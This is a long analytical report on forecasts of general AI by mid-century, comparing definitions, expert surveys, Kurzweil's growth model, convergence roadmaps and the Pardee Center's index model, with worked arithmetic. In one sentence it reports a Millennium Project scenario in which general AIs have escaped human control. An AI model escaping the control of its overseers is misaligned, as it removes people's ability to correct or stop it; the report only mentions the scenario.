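# Forecasts of general AI by 2050 and the technologies expected to bring it about

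## What do these forecasts mean by narrow and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do. For most of its history, the field has produced machines with one skill each, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. Forecasters of general AI try to predict when a machine will be able to do more or less any mental work a person can do. Many of them give dates near 2050, both in popular articles and in work from universities and research institutes. Many also expect general AI to come from a combination of technologies, including connected devices, specialised chips, supercomputers and sensors.

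A common scheme, used in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017), a working paper from the Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver, divides AI into three stages. Narrow AI does a single kind of task, such as Google's automated translation. General AI, or AGI, is one system with human-like ability across every cognitive area, from language and perception to planning. Superintelligence, a term the paper takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect far beyond people in nearly every domain. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but whether anybody has built a general AI is in dispute. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said in September 2026 that general AI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026)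 points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

Scott and colleagues treat the three stages as a single progression. They expect general AI to develop "bottom-up", as narrow technologies improve and then combine, and they call this "conceivably the only way that AGI is likely to emerge".

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different scheme, a grid that rates a system on how well it performs compared with skilled adults and on how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, on this grid as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which means skill at the 99th percentile in one domain. AlphaGo could keep getting better at Go without becoming any more general. A forecaster who counts progress in narrow systems as progress towards general AI is therefore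 assuming that narrow skills add up to general ability, and the three-stage scheme makes this assumption easy to miss.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as yes-or-no. They instead grade it in five steps, by the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a system is narrow if a person must reprogram it when its context changes a little, and generality comes in degrees, with human beings probably some way short of the maximum. If generality does come in degrees, there is no natural point at which a machine becomes general, so each forecaster has to pick one.

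### Where forecasters set the bar

In the Pardee Center's forecast, Scott and colleagues declare general AI present when their index of machine IQ reaches about 60, which they equate with a person of very low intelligence. The standard is low only for reasoning, because their model also requires robotics to be at the top of its scale by then. A robot at that level can handle a wide range of jobs for which nobody trained it.

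Surveys of experts mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, chose it for a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013, to avoid labels like "artificial general intelligence" that belonged to particular camps. They defined an HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that they might have done better to explain "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. One expert who replied could not say what a typical human is.

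Grace, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used the same label for a much stricter standard when they polled 2,778 AI researchers. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except for tasks such as jury service that are meant to be done by a human. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had used an intermediate standard, which requires machines to do over 90% of the tasks in a standard catalogue of current occupations better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that this rewording limits comparison between the surveys.

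These definitions are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, at one point attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition to the survey by Grace and colleagues. Language models largely drafted the review, and people checked it.

The two higher survey bars are both defined in terms of "machines" in the plural, and Zhang and colleagues add that the machines need only succeed "collectively". Under a literal reading, a collection of narrow systems, one for each task, would meet the bar even if none of them were general.

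Economic definitions judge a system by the value of the work it can do. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues quote this definition and note that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much "most" is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), wrote a more precise definition for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

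Other definitions have little to do with jobs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that a system should match. "Transformative AI", a term Sarma and colleagues trace to Holden Karnofsky, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works internally. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports an interview, some months before Huang's September remark, in which he said that AGI had already come. He meant an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

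### One machine against several bars

Suppose a machine can prove theorems and write software as well as the best specialists, and can do all other desk work, from contracts to accounts, better than nine in ten professionals at a modest price. But it cannot cook a meal when it controls a robot body in a stranger's kitchen. It would probably fail even the "coffee test", one of the older proposals that Scott and colleagues list, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make coffee.

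Is this general AI?

| Bar | Does the machine clear it? |
|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues: machine IQ of about 60, with robotics at the top of its scale | No. The reasoning is far above the line and the robotics far below it. |
| Müller and Bostrom: most professions, as well as a typical human | Depends on whether "most" counts professions or workers. |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply | No, if cooking is a task. |
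| *Forecasting AI Progress*: over 90% of catalogued work tasks | Probably not, since the catalogue covers manual jobs as well. |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Depends on how much of the economy's value comes from desk work. |
| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*: non-physical work at the 90th percentile | Yes. |

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything that will happen. Both expect the desk machine in 2032 and a robot that can cook in anyone's kitchen in 2060 (the years are made up). One uses the Forecasting Research Institute's bar and answers 2032, while the other uses the bar of Grace and colleagues and answers 2060. Learning more about AI would not bring their answers together, because they differ only in which bar they use.

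Some authors avoid the problem by treating cognitive and physical work as separate milestones. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) uses "AGI" only for systems that match people on all cognitive tasks, and separately assumes that robots for physical work will arrive soon afterwards.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and when they would be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The pooled answers were 2047 and 2116, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have taken the labour question to be about adoption, despite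 its explicit wording. Just before that question, they had been made to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues undisturbed.

### What the date is a date of

Forecasts that use the same definition of general AI can still refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy. The gaps can be long. Factory electrification in the United States took two to four decades to show up in productivity across the sector, though Sarma and colleagues warn that software may spread much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

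Most survey dates are the year by which respondents put the chance of arrival at 50%. Grace and colleagues report 2047 for HLMI, meaning that the pooled forecast considers it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. The same answers give a 10% chance by 2027, which is more relevant than the central estimate for readers worried about early arrival. To pool the answers, Grace and colleagues drew a probability curve through each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average crosses 50%. The resulting year may differ from the one the median researcher would have named.

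Müller and Bostrom used ordinary medians, with half the answers earlier and half later. Their median for a 50% chance was 2040, while the mean of the same answers was 2081. The mean was later because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none in the past. Both the medians and the means exclude respondents who ticked "never", who made up 4% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question.

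The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. A consistent person's answers should fit the same curve either way, but respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so their published year gives both equal weight.

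Forecast ranges can also mean different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which puts half the probability between those years. The Pardee Center's "between 2040 and 2050" covers two levels of machine intelligence and gives no probability, so its narrower range doesn't show greater confidence. Scott and colleagues forecast a machine of low human intelligence as early as 2040 and one of average human intelligence between 2046 and 2050.

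Some dates hold only if the event happens at all. The institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists; the median expert said 80%. Then it asked for the year, supposing that this does happen, and the median answer was 2050. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", with even odds. But half of 80% is 40%. To get even odds overall one needs the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and that falls somewhere in the late 2050s if one draws a straight line between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.)

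A scenario is different again, because its author claims no probability for it. The Pardee Center's dates come from its Current Path, a projection in which present policies and conditions continue and no major paradigm shift occurs. Users can raise or lower the growth rates. Readers can sensibly ask what would have to be true for such a date to be right. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in general more like scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for contingencies whose likelihood they still dispute.

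### Four ways of getting to 2050

Dates near the middle of the century come from four kinds of forecast. An expert survey pools the years or probabilities that researchers give, as in the surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues. A compute model estimates how much computation general AI would need, often based on the human brain, and projects when that much will be available. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, whose median Sarma and colleagues give as around 2050. An index model scores several technologies, grows the scores at assumed rates and finds the year in which they cross a threshold. Scott and colleagues used this method to reach their dates. A futurist roadmap is one author's dated account of how technology will develop. Scott and colleagues cite Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example and list its date for general AI as around 2045.

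## Why do popular roadmaps expect converging technologies to produce general AI by 2050?

Most futurist roadmaps expect general AI to come from convergence, the idea that separate technologies speed one another up and combine into abilities that none of them has alone. Sensors supply data, cheaper chips let engineers use more of it, and the resulting AI helps them design better sensors and chips. If each round of improvement is faster than the last, general AI that would take a century at today's pace could arrive in a few decades.

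Although these roadmaps have 2050 in their titles, some authors use the year only as the end of the period they consider and expect general AI well before then.

### What the roadmaps forecast

The most elaborate roadmap is the Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a three-year study of the future of work by an international think tank. It used Delphi surveys, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. Erwin counts nine surveys in *Additional Reading*, a summary for the Association of Professional Futurists, with four used to build scenarios and five to assess what governments, companies and others could do. More than 450 people from over 50 countries took part, including futurists, AI professionals, economists and artists.

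The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) contains three stories told from the year 2050. In one, the world's six billion workers have split into employees, the self-employed, informal workers and a billion people without work. In another, governments have failed to prepare, two billion people are unemployed or between jobs, and general AIs have escaped human control. In the happiest, a basic income has freed most people from needing a job. General AI arrives in the 2030s in all three, and the stories differ in how well people handle it. They don't cover the possibility that it comes late or never, so their agreement on the 2030s is no evidence for that date.

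The Millennium Project chose 2050 because that left time for second- and third-order consequences and for cultures to change. It assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. The 450 experts suggested material for the scenarios and commented on drafts, which does not mean they predicted general AI by the 2030s.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has given the best-known dates. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person, by 2029. According to Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a newsletter by an admirer, he has forecast human-level AI for that year since 1999. Scott and colleagues list 2045 as his date for general AI, but he uses that year for the "singularity", when people will have merged with AI and their intelligence will expand "a millionfold", as he put it in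 a lecture covered in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He stood by both years in an interview with Science Friday, an American radio programme, though he thought the 2029 milestone would probably come early. He gives single dates without probabilities, but supports them with a model of growth.

Amy Webb, who leads the consultancy Future Today Institute, expects AI, advanced sensors and bioengineering to drive a new "technology supercycle", but she gives no date for general AI. Webb and Jordan (2024), in *The Era of Living Intelligence*, adapt the term from economics, where it means a long period of strong growth, such as the one they date from 1982 to 2001. They say earlier waves each grew out of a single general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, and were more "linear". They assert that the new wave will be exponential and illustrate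 this with dozens of examples, but give no odds. Their most concrete forecast is that the convergence could automate about half of today's business activities much sooner than people had projected.

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ian Khan, a futurist who sells keynote speeches and workshops, gives each decade its own stage. He predicts the first true general AI by 2035, neural interfaces as standard tools by 2045, superintelligence by 2055 and the first successful mind uploading by 2060. Yet he labels the 2050s the era of "Artificial General Intelligence", even though he expects it by 2035. He also projects that AI will contribute to 60–70% of new scientific discoveries by 2038, but shows no calculation behind that range. He writes that he can "state with certainty" that the AI of 2050 will be very different from today's narrow tools, but he gives no reasoning for this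 claim or for his dates.

### How could one technology speed up another?

Together, the roadmaps describe a loop, though no single author argues for all four steps. Devices and sensors record data about the world. Better chips process the data more efficiently. Supercomputers built with those chips train larger and more capable models. Engineers then use the models to design better devices and chips.

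Webb and Jordan make the best case for the data step. Companies have trained their language models largely on books and websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Good text is running short, and copyright lawsuits are shrinking the supply. Webb and Jordan conclude that models will face diminishing returns unless they also learn from images and other sensory data, and that companies will have to invent new devices to collect this data. They expect this to lead from language models, which predict what to say next, to "large action models", which predict what to do next. The argument is sensible, but it holds only if companies have no other way around the shortage of text.

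In the Millennium Project's mixed-outcome scenario, general AI comes from a "Great Brain Race" between American, European and Chinese brain-research projects, together with narrow systems such as IBM's Watson. The AI then rewrites its own code with the help of feedback from the Internet of Things (physical objects with sensors and network links), so the sensors only improve an AI that is already general. The Millennium Project includes connected devices among its "Next Technologies", along with robotics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, drones, 3D printing and several others, and refers to "the extraordinary synergies among these technologies". It does not explain how they would help anyone build a general AI in the first place.

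Kurzweil argues that computation will keep getting cheaper. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that progress speeds up because people use the methods from one stage of technology to build the next, and because they spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. Five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, had sustained the trend. Each improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled out, and another took over. Kurzweil therefore expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 but computing to keep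 improving.

Two equations describe the core of the law. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. He adds a further assumption, that total spending on computers grows exponentially too and makes knowledge accumulate faster. Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution he prints is a slightly slower curve, but his equations do lead to this "double exponential" when one solves them.) The curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is

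calculations per second per 1,000 dollars = 10^E, where E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projects that computers will reach that level around 2023, and the level of all human brains together around 2049. The projected growth is so steep that if a brain performs a hundred times more calculations than he supposed, the date moves by only about six years.

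The assumption that computing power (V) stays proportional to knowledge (W) needs defending. It means that each further bit of knowledge raises computing power by as much as the last. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations usually multiply computing power rather than add a fixed amount to it. But if good ideas get harder to find, and computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, the same equations with constant spending show computing power growing by the same amount every year. The acceleration therefore depends on the assumption about returns to knowledge, and the historical curve supports that assumption only as long as the past pattern holds.

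Kurzweil calls enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for general intelligence and treats the software as a separate problem, which he proposes to solve by copying the brain. Scientists would scan a frozen brain slice by slice, and later send blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one, which he thought would be feasible by 2030. Big Think's *What's the Big Idea?* reports that he expects a full synthetic model of the brain by 2029. The dates for human-level AI therefore depend on a forecast about neuroscience as well as one about chips, and the trend in computing prices can't support the neuroscience forecast by itself. The other authors say less about how computation would produce general intelligence, although the prediction that AI will be general depends on this step and it has the weakest support. Webb and Jordan assume that models will become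 much more capable once they get richer data. The Millennium Project's scenario has narrow AI and brain research lead to general AI without explaining how, and Khan doesn't discuss the matter.

Kurzweil has some historical support for the idea that AI will in turn lead to better hardware. He points out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas by 2004 computers worked out many details of the next generation's design. Webb and Jordan cite GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that has identified 421,000 potentially stable new crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries, microchips and solar panels. Laboratories have made more than 700 of them. That is an impressive number, but turning a stable crystal into a better chip would take much more work.

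Webb and Jordan hope that bioengineering will contribute to the same part of the loop, with computers grown from living cells that one day ease the shortage of AI chips and use far less energy. They cite a dish of about a million human and mouse brain cells that learned to play the video game Pong, and a DNA computer that, they admit, takes hours to do simple computations. Both experiments are interesting, but neither has yet contributed anything to building general AI.

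### Do the gains multiply?

Even if every step in the loop works, the date depends on how the gains combine. Kurzweil writes that "independent innovations multiply each other's effect," citing a better type of circuit, more efficient wiring and a processor that starts one instruction before it has finished another. This is plausible for a single processor, since one that runs twice as many cycles per second and does twice as much per cycle does four times the work. Gains in data, chips and supercomputers may not multiply in the same way.

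Suppose that three inputs to general AI grow by 30%, 40% and 50% a year. Suppose also that general AI needs a 1,000-fold improvement on 2025 in whatever the three produce together. (All of these numbers are made up.)

| How the inputs combine | Growth per year | After ten years | General AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects multiply | 2.7-fold | about 23,000-fold | 2032 |
| Doubling all three doubles the result | 1.4-fold | about 28-fold | 2046 |
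| The slowest input limits the result | 1.3-fold | about 14-fold | 2051 |

The technologies and their growth rates are the same in every row, but the dates are up to 19 years apart. Convergence brings general AI early only if the effects multiply. That is a strong assumption, because it means that doubling each of the three inputs makes the result eight times as large. If the slowest input sets the limit, faster progress in the others doesn't help. For example, a better processor won't stop a robot with a poor sense of touch from dropping things. Under this assumption, the last date would still be 2051 even if chip performance grew by 100% a year instead of 50%.

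Real inputs probably lie between the extremes. For instance, engineers can sometimes make up for scarce data with extra computation, but only up to a point. A roadmap that relies on convergence therefore needs to specify which inputs can substitute for which, and none of these roadmaps does. The Millennium Project gives others the good advice to "forecast synergies among the full range of next technologies", but its own scenarios included synergies before anyone had made such forecasts.

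Repeated doubling can quickly produce enormous numbers. Hyzy (2025), in *How Will AI Change the World by 2050?*, an article on the technology site Built In, starts from Moore's law, stated as a doubling of computing power about every 18 months. He writes that this "projects a substantial 3,000-fold increase" by 2050. But at that rate, computing power would double nearly 17 times in 25 years, an increase of about 100,000-fold. A 3,000-fold increase would require a doubling only about every 26 months. Hyzy then applies Kurzweil's law, under which the doublings themselves speed up, and arrives at 33,000-fold, about a third of what a steady doubling every 18 months would give.

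Hyzy then combines "four converging exponential technologies" (AI, biotech, quantum computing and nanotechnology) with AI's supposed ability to compress a century of progress into five to ten years, and reports a theoretical improvement of 5.8 × 10^20 in "technological capability". He doesn't show how he calculated this. Multiplying together a 155,000-fold improvement in each of the four technologies gives about that number, but there is no obvious reason to multiply progress in biotech by progress in quantum computing. Technological capability also has no unit, so nobody in 2050 could check whether the forecast came true. The rest of the article is more cautious. It describes five possible futures without assigning them probabilities, and in one of them AI levels off at "an advanced but limited level".

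### Are technologies converging faster?

Webb and Jordan look for signs of convergence in business. They found that the number of company earnings reports mentioning both AI and the Internet of Things had grown by 61% since the third quarter of 2022. That was the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release led companies of every kind to talk about AI, so the increase may mostly reflect the popularity of the term "AI". Their count of sensor patents rose from 2021 to 2022, fell, and then steadied at a higher level. They also list investments, such as $142 million in EvolutionaryScale, a company that uses AI to design proteins. Webb and Jordan concede that "spending alone does not guarantee innovation" and that the signals are still subtle.

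Patents allow a more systematic test, because patent offices label every invention with codes for the technologies it involves. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 2.6 million American patents into 634 technologies. The average patent covered 1.47 of these technologies in 1984 and 2.06 in 2018. Since 2013, more than half of all patents have covered at least two.

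A popular technology will appear alongside many others by chance, so Huang and colleagues also calculated how often each combination would occur if inventors mixed technologies at random. They kept only the combinations that occurred more often than that and were among the most frequent 10%. Combinations that cross the patent system's broadest divisions increased sharply after 2006. The average combination grew from 2.18 technologies in the earliest years to 3.11 in the latest. Chemistry's share of the technologies in new combinations fell from about 21% to 8%, while the share of physics, the division that includes computing, rose from about 22% to 31%.

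This is decent evidence that inventors combine technologies more than they used to, and that computing is now central to those combinations. That fits the general picture in the roadmaps, but the pace is much slower. The number of technologies per patent rose from 1.47 to 2.06 in 34 years, or about 1% a year. Some of that rise could come from examiners assigning more codes per patent, which a count of codes can't separate from a real change in what people invent.

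Huang and colleagues also trained a program to predict which technologies would combine next, using only data from earlier years. It scored above 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test was easier than real forecasting, because the program had to pick out the combinations that later appeared from a list with three decoys for each real one, while a forecaster faces vastly more possible combinations. Still, the result suggests that convergence follows patterns regular enough to study, and that researchers could run a similar test on the combinations the roadmaps emphasise.

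The trend analysis stops with patents filed in 2018 because the office had not yet processed many of the later applications, so it misses the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Studies from other teams might add less independent support than hoped, since *AI-Enhanced Multi-Dimensional Measurement of Technological Convergence through Heterogeneous Graph and Semantic Learning* (2025) describes patents and their classification codes as the foundation of the whole field. A shared code shows only that one invention drew on two technologies, not that either technology improved faster as a result. Evidence of faster improvement is needed before a roadmap can use convergence to justify an earlier date.

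## How does a model turn narrow progress into a date?

Unlike the roadmaps, the Pardee Center's 2017 model specifies how progress in separate technologies would add up to general AI, so readers can check it. Scott and colleagues derived their range of 2040 to 2050 from scores for six narrow technologies and a rule for when those scores amount to general AI.

Scott and colleagues built the calculation into International Futures (IFs), a free computer model of world development that links population, the economy, energy, health and other systems in 186 countries. IFs runs in yearly steps to 2100 and beyond, according to the *Model Documentation* of the IAMC, a consortium of research groups that build such models. The AI part is much simpler than the rest. It treats the world as a single unit, and nothing else in IFs depends on it, so general AI can arrive in the model in 2040 without changing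 anyone's job or wages. Scott and colleagues left those effects to later work.

### Six technologies, scored out of ten

Each technology has an index that runs from 0, for no development, to 10, for complete development. The starting scores are for 2015.

| Technology | Score in 2015 | What a score of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a person, from far less data than programs needed in 2017 |
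| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a person and is hard to fool |
| Natural language processing | 2 | Transcribes and translates with about 95% accuracy, and holds complex conversations on topics it wasn't trained for |
| Internet of Things | 2 | Smart homes and cities are normal in most big urban areas of rich countries, automated transport is widespread, and privacy worries are settled |
| Robotics | 1 | Handles a wide range of tasks it wasn't trained for, perhaps any general task as well as a person |
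| Reasoning, planning and decision-making | 1 | Matches people in reasoning, planning, language, vision and decisions, with a sense of purpose |

Scott and colleagues chose the starting scores by judgement, after looking at test results, funding and research activity. In ImageNet, a competition to label photographs, the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2015. Microsoft reported 4.94% in 2015, slightly better than the human rate of 5.1%. The researchers still gave vision only a 3, because programs were easy to fool. Barely noticeable changes to a picture had led one program to classify a lion as a library. Language scored lower, although a program from the Chinese company Baidu already recognised spoken English and Mandarin better than people did. In a 2016 contest designed to test whether machines understand language, the best entry got 58%, little better than guessing.

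These are good reasons to keep the scores well below 10, but they don't explain why vision should get a 3 rather than a 5. The scale has no unit, so nobody can measure whether the step from 3 to 4 in vision is as large as the step from 8 to 9, or whether a 3 in vision is comparable to a 3 in machine learning.

Reasoning largely determines the date, but the evidence for it is the thinnest. Scott and colleagues describe it as a "spillover category" for abilities that general AI needs, and cite only one application, in mathematical proof. They list no competition results or market figures for it.

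Several of the six technologies are already general by the time they score 10, so they don't have to combine into something general. Scott and colleagues define general AI as a system that can do a range of tasks it has never seen or prepared for. Their description of a robot that scores 10 is almost the same, and a machine that can learn almost any task as well as a person is hard to call narrow. The difficult step, from a better photo-labelling program to one that understands what it sees, falls partway up a scale, where it looks like more of the same progress.

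### How fast do the scores grow?

Scott and colleagues estimated a separate growth rate for each index. They considered test results, the complexity of the technology, the size and expected growth of its market and, where they had figures, the number of academic publications. They give no formula for combining these and do not list the resulting rates, but their dates imply average rates. Vision rises from 3 to between 9 and 10 by around 2040, or just under 5% a year. The Internet of Things rises from 2 to 9 by around 2038, or nearly 7% a year. Analysts they cite expected sales to grow much faster. The machine learning market, for instance, was expected to grow from $613 million in 2015 to $3.7 billion in 2021, or about 35% a year. Sales growth has no obvious conversion into points on a ten-point scale.

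Scott and colleagues write that if they had built the model five to ten years earlier, every technology's index would have started at 1. The indices for vision and machine learning had therefore tripled in that time, a rise of between 12% and 25% a year. Even at the lower rate, vision would have reached 10 in about 2026. The model instead slows growth as an index approaches 10. That is reasonable if the remaining problems are harder, but the amount of slowing is another judgement, and it delays the date when vision reaches 10 by well over a decade.

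Reasoning has the opposite problem, because it had shown no growth on the authors' scale. It would have scored 1 in the earlier period and still scored 1 in 2015, though the whole-number scores could hide some growth. The authors then project that it will rise fivefold in 25 years. It may have been reasonable to expect reasoning to start improving quickly, as vision had, but the past scores provide no basis for a particular rate.

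### From six scores to a machine IQ

Under the transition rule, general AI arrives when five of the indices reach 10 and reasoning reaches 5. Since growth tapers off near the top of the scale, "reach 10" presumably means "get close to 10". At the transition, a new index, machine IQ, stands at about 60. It then climbs as reasoning improves, and levels off towards 200 as reasoning approaches 10. Scott and colleagues intend machine IQ to correspond roughly to human IQ scores.

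| Machine IQ | Human equivalent | Year in the Current Path |
|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | Very low intelligence (general AI begins) | As early as 2040 |
| 90–110 | Average | 2046–2050 |
| 144 | High | 2055–2057 |
| About 180 | Matched by only a handful of people (superintelligence begins) | About 2090 |

It is odd that general AI would arrive at a machine IQ of only about 60. According to the rule, machines by then can learn almost any task as well as a person, hold complex conversations on unfamiliar topics and see as well as people do. It is hard to imagine a person with an IQ of 60 doing all of that. Weak reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the low score, because a machine that reasons very badly could hardly learn almost any task as well as a person.

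The model's date for superintelligence is late mostly because reasoning can't go above 10 and machine IQ levels off at 200. Machine IQ rises by 84 points between 2040 and about 2056, or more than five points a year, but the next 36 points take about 34 years. Scott and colleagues expect general AI to bring more investment and know-how, which would lead to still better AI. That feedback should speed up progress, yet progress in the model slows down. The model therefore gives little evidence that superintelligence would take until 2090.

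The limit of 200 is also low for a superintelligence, which is supposed to be far beyond any person. Scott and colleagues mention that Marilyn vos Savant, an American columnist, has a recorded IQ of 228, which is higher than the most intelligent machine in the Current Path would score.

This model doesn't support the idea that converging technologies speed one another up. Popular accounts could easily cite it that way, because it includes sensors, robots and machine learning and produces general AI by 2050. But each index grows at its own rate, and general AI arrives only when the slowest condition is met, as in the "slowest input limits the result" case from the previous section. If the Internet of Things grew twice as fast, general AI would arrive in the same year in the model. If it grew much more slowly, general AI wouldn't arrive until rich countries had smart cities and had settled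 their worries about privacy, and it isn't clear why general AI would need either.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The 2040 date depends on reasoning rising from 1 to 5 in 25 years. With steady growth at a rate g,

1 × (1 + g)^25 = 5,

so g is about 6.7% a year. This is an average, since the growth rate in the model falls as the score rises, but it is close enough to show how much the date depends on each choice.

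The date depends heavily on the starting score. A score of 1 could have been rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5. At the same growth rate, starting at 1.5 brings general AI forward to 2034, and starting at 0.5 delays it to 2051. Rounding alone can thus move the date across a wider range than the published forecast of 2040 to 2050. If Scott and colleagues had given reasoning a 2, as they did for language, the date would have been 2029. The threshold has less effect, since lowering it to 4 gives about 2037 and raising it to 6 gives about 2043.

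Scott and colleagues also ran four scenarios with faster or slower progress. The next table compares their dates for general AI with the dates calculated by changing the 6.7% rate by the stated amount.

| Scenario | Stated pace | Simple arithmetic | Scott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated AI | Roughly double | 2028 | Around 2030 |
| Accelerated AI (2) | 50% faster | 2032 | 2035–2038 |
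| Stalled AI | Half | 2064 | About 2051 |
| Stalled AI (2) | 50% slower | 2064 | Mid-2060s |

The two slow scenarios have the same stated pace, but their dates are well over a decade apart. Only Stalled AI (2) fits that pace. At half speed, the model would reach a machine IQ just above 144 in 2100, the level the Current Path reaches in 2057 or 2058. This is close to the figure of about 150 that Scott and colleagues report.

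The 2051 date probably comes from halving every machine's IQ score while AI progresses at the usual speed, rather than from halving the speed. Scott and colleagues explain that Accelerated AI and Stalled AI alter the final level of AI as well as its pace. If Stalled AI simply halves machine IQ in every year, general AI begins when the Current Path reaches an IQ of 120, in 2051 or 2052. The halved score in 2100 would be a little over 90, and Scott and colleagues give about 90 in one sentence and about 100 in another. Doubling the score gives roughly 360 in 2100, close to the 350 they report for Accelerated AI, and puts superintelligence near the middle of the century, as they do. This explanation is a reconstruction from the published numbers, but it fits them well.

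The published range for Accelerated AI (2) has a simpler explanation. If progress is 50% faster, a machine of average human intelligence arrives in about 2036–2038 instead of 2046–2050, which almost matches that range. Scott and colleagues seem to have used "general AI" to mean this machine in Accelerated AI (2) and the IQ-60 machine in Stalled AI (2).

### Which rule produced the 2040 date?

More seriously, the forecast contradicts its own transition rule. Under that rule, general AI can't arrive until robotics and language score 9 or 10, which they do around 2050 in the Current Path. Yet Scott and colleagues date general AI from 2040.

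The paper describes the transition to general AI in three ways. In the summary, general AI arrives as all six indices approach 10. In the description of the variables, reasoning has to reach only 5, but the other five indices must reach 10. In the discussion of the results, general AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5, and the other technologies only have to be "advanced" and better integrated. Only the last description allows a date of 2040. If the other five indices must get close to 10, the date is about 2050. If reasoning must also get close to 10, general AI would arrive near the end of the century, around when the model predicts superintelligence.

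Scott and colleagues explain "between 2040 and 2050" by tying 2040 to a machine of very low intelligence and the years from 2046 to 2050 to one of average intelligence. Both machines would exist before robotics and language had met the stated condition. This explanation differs from a more charitable reading, in which the range begins when reasoning is good enough and ends when everything else is.

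They also give two meanings to a reasoning score of 10. In one passage it means a machine on a par with people, and in another it corresponds to a machine IQ near 200. In the Current Path, those two machines arrive about four decades apart.

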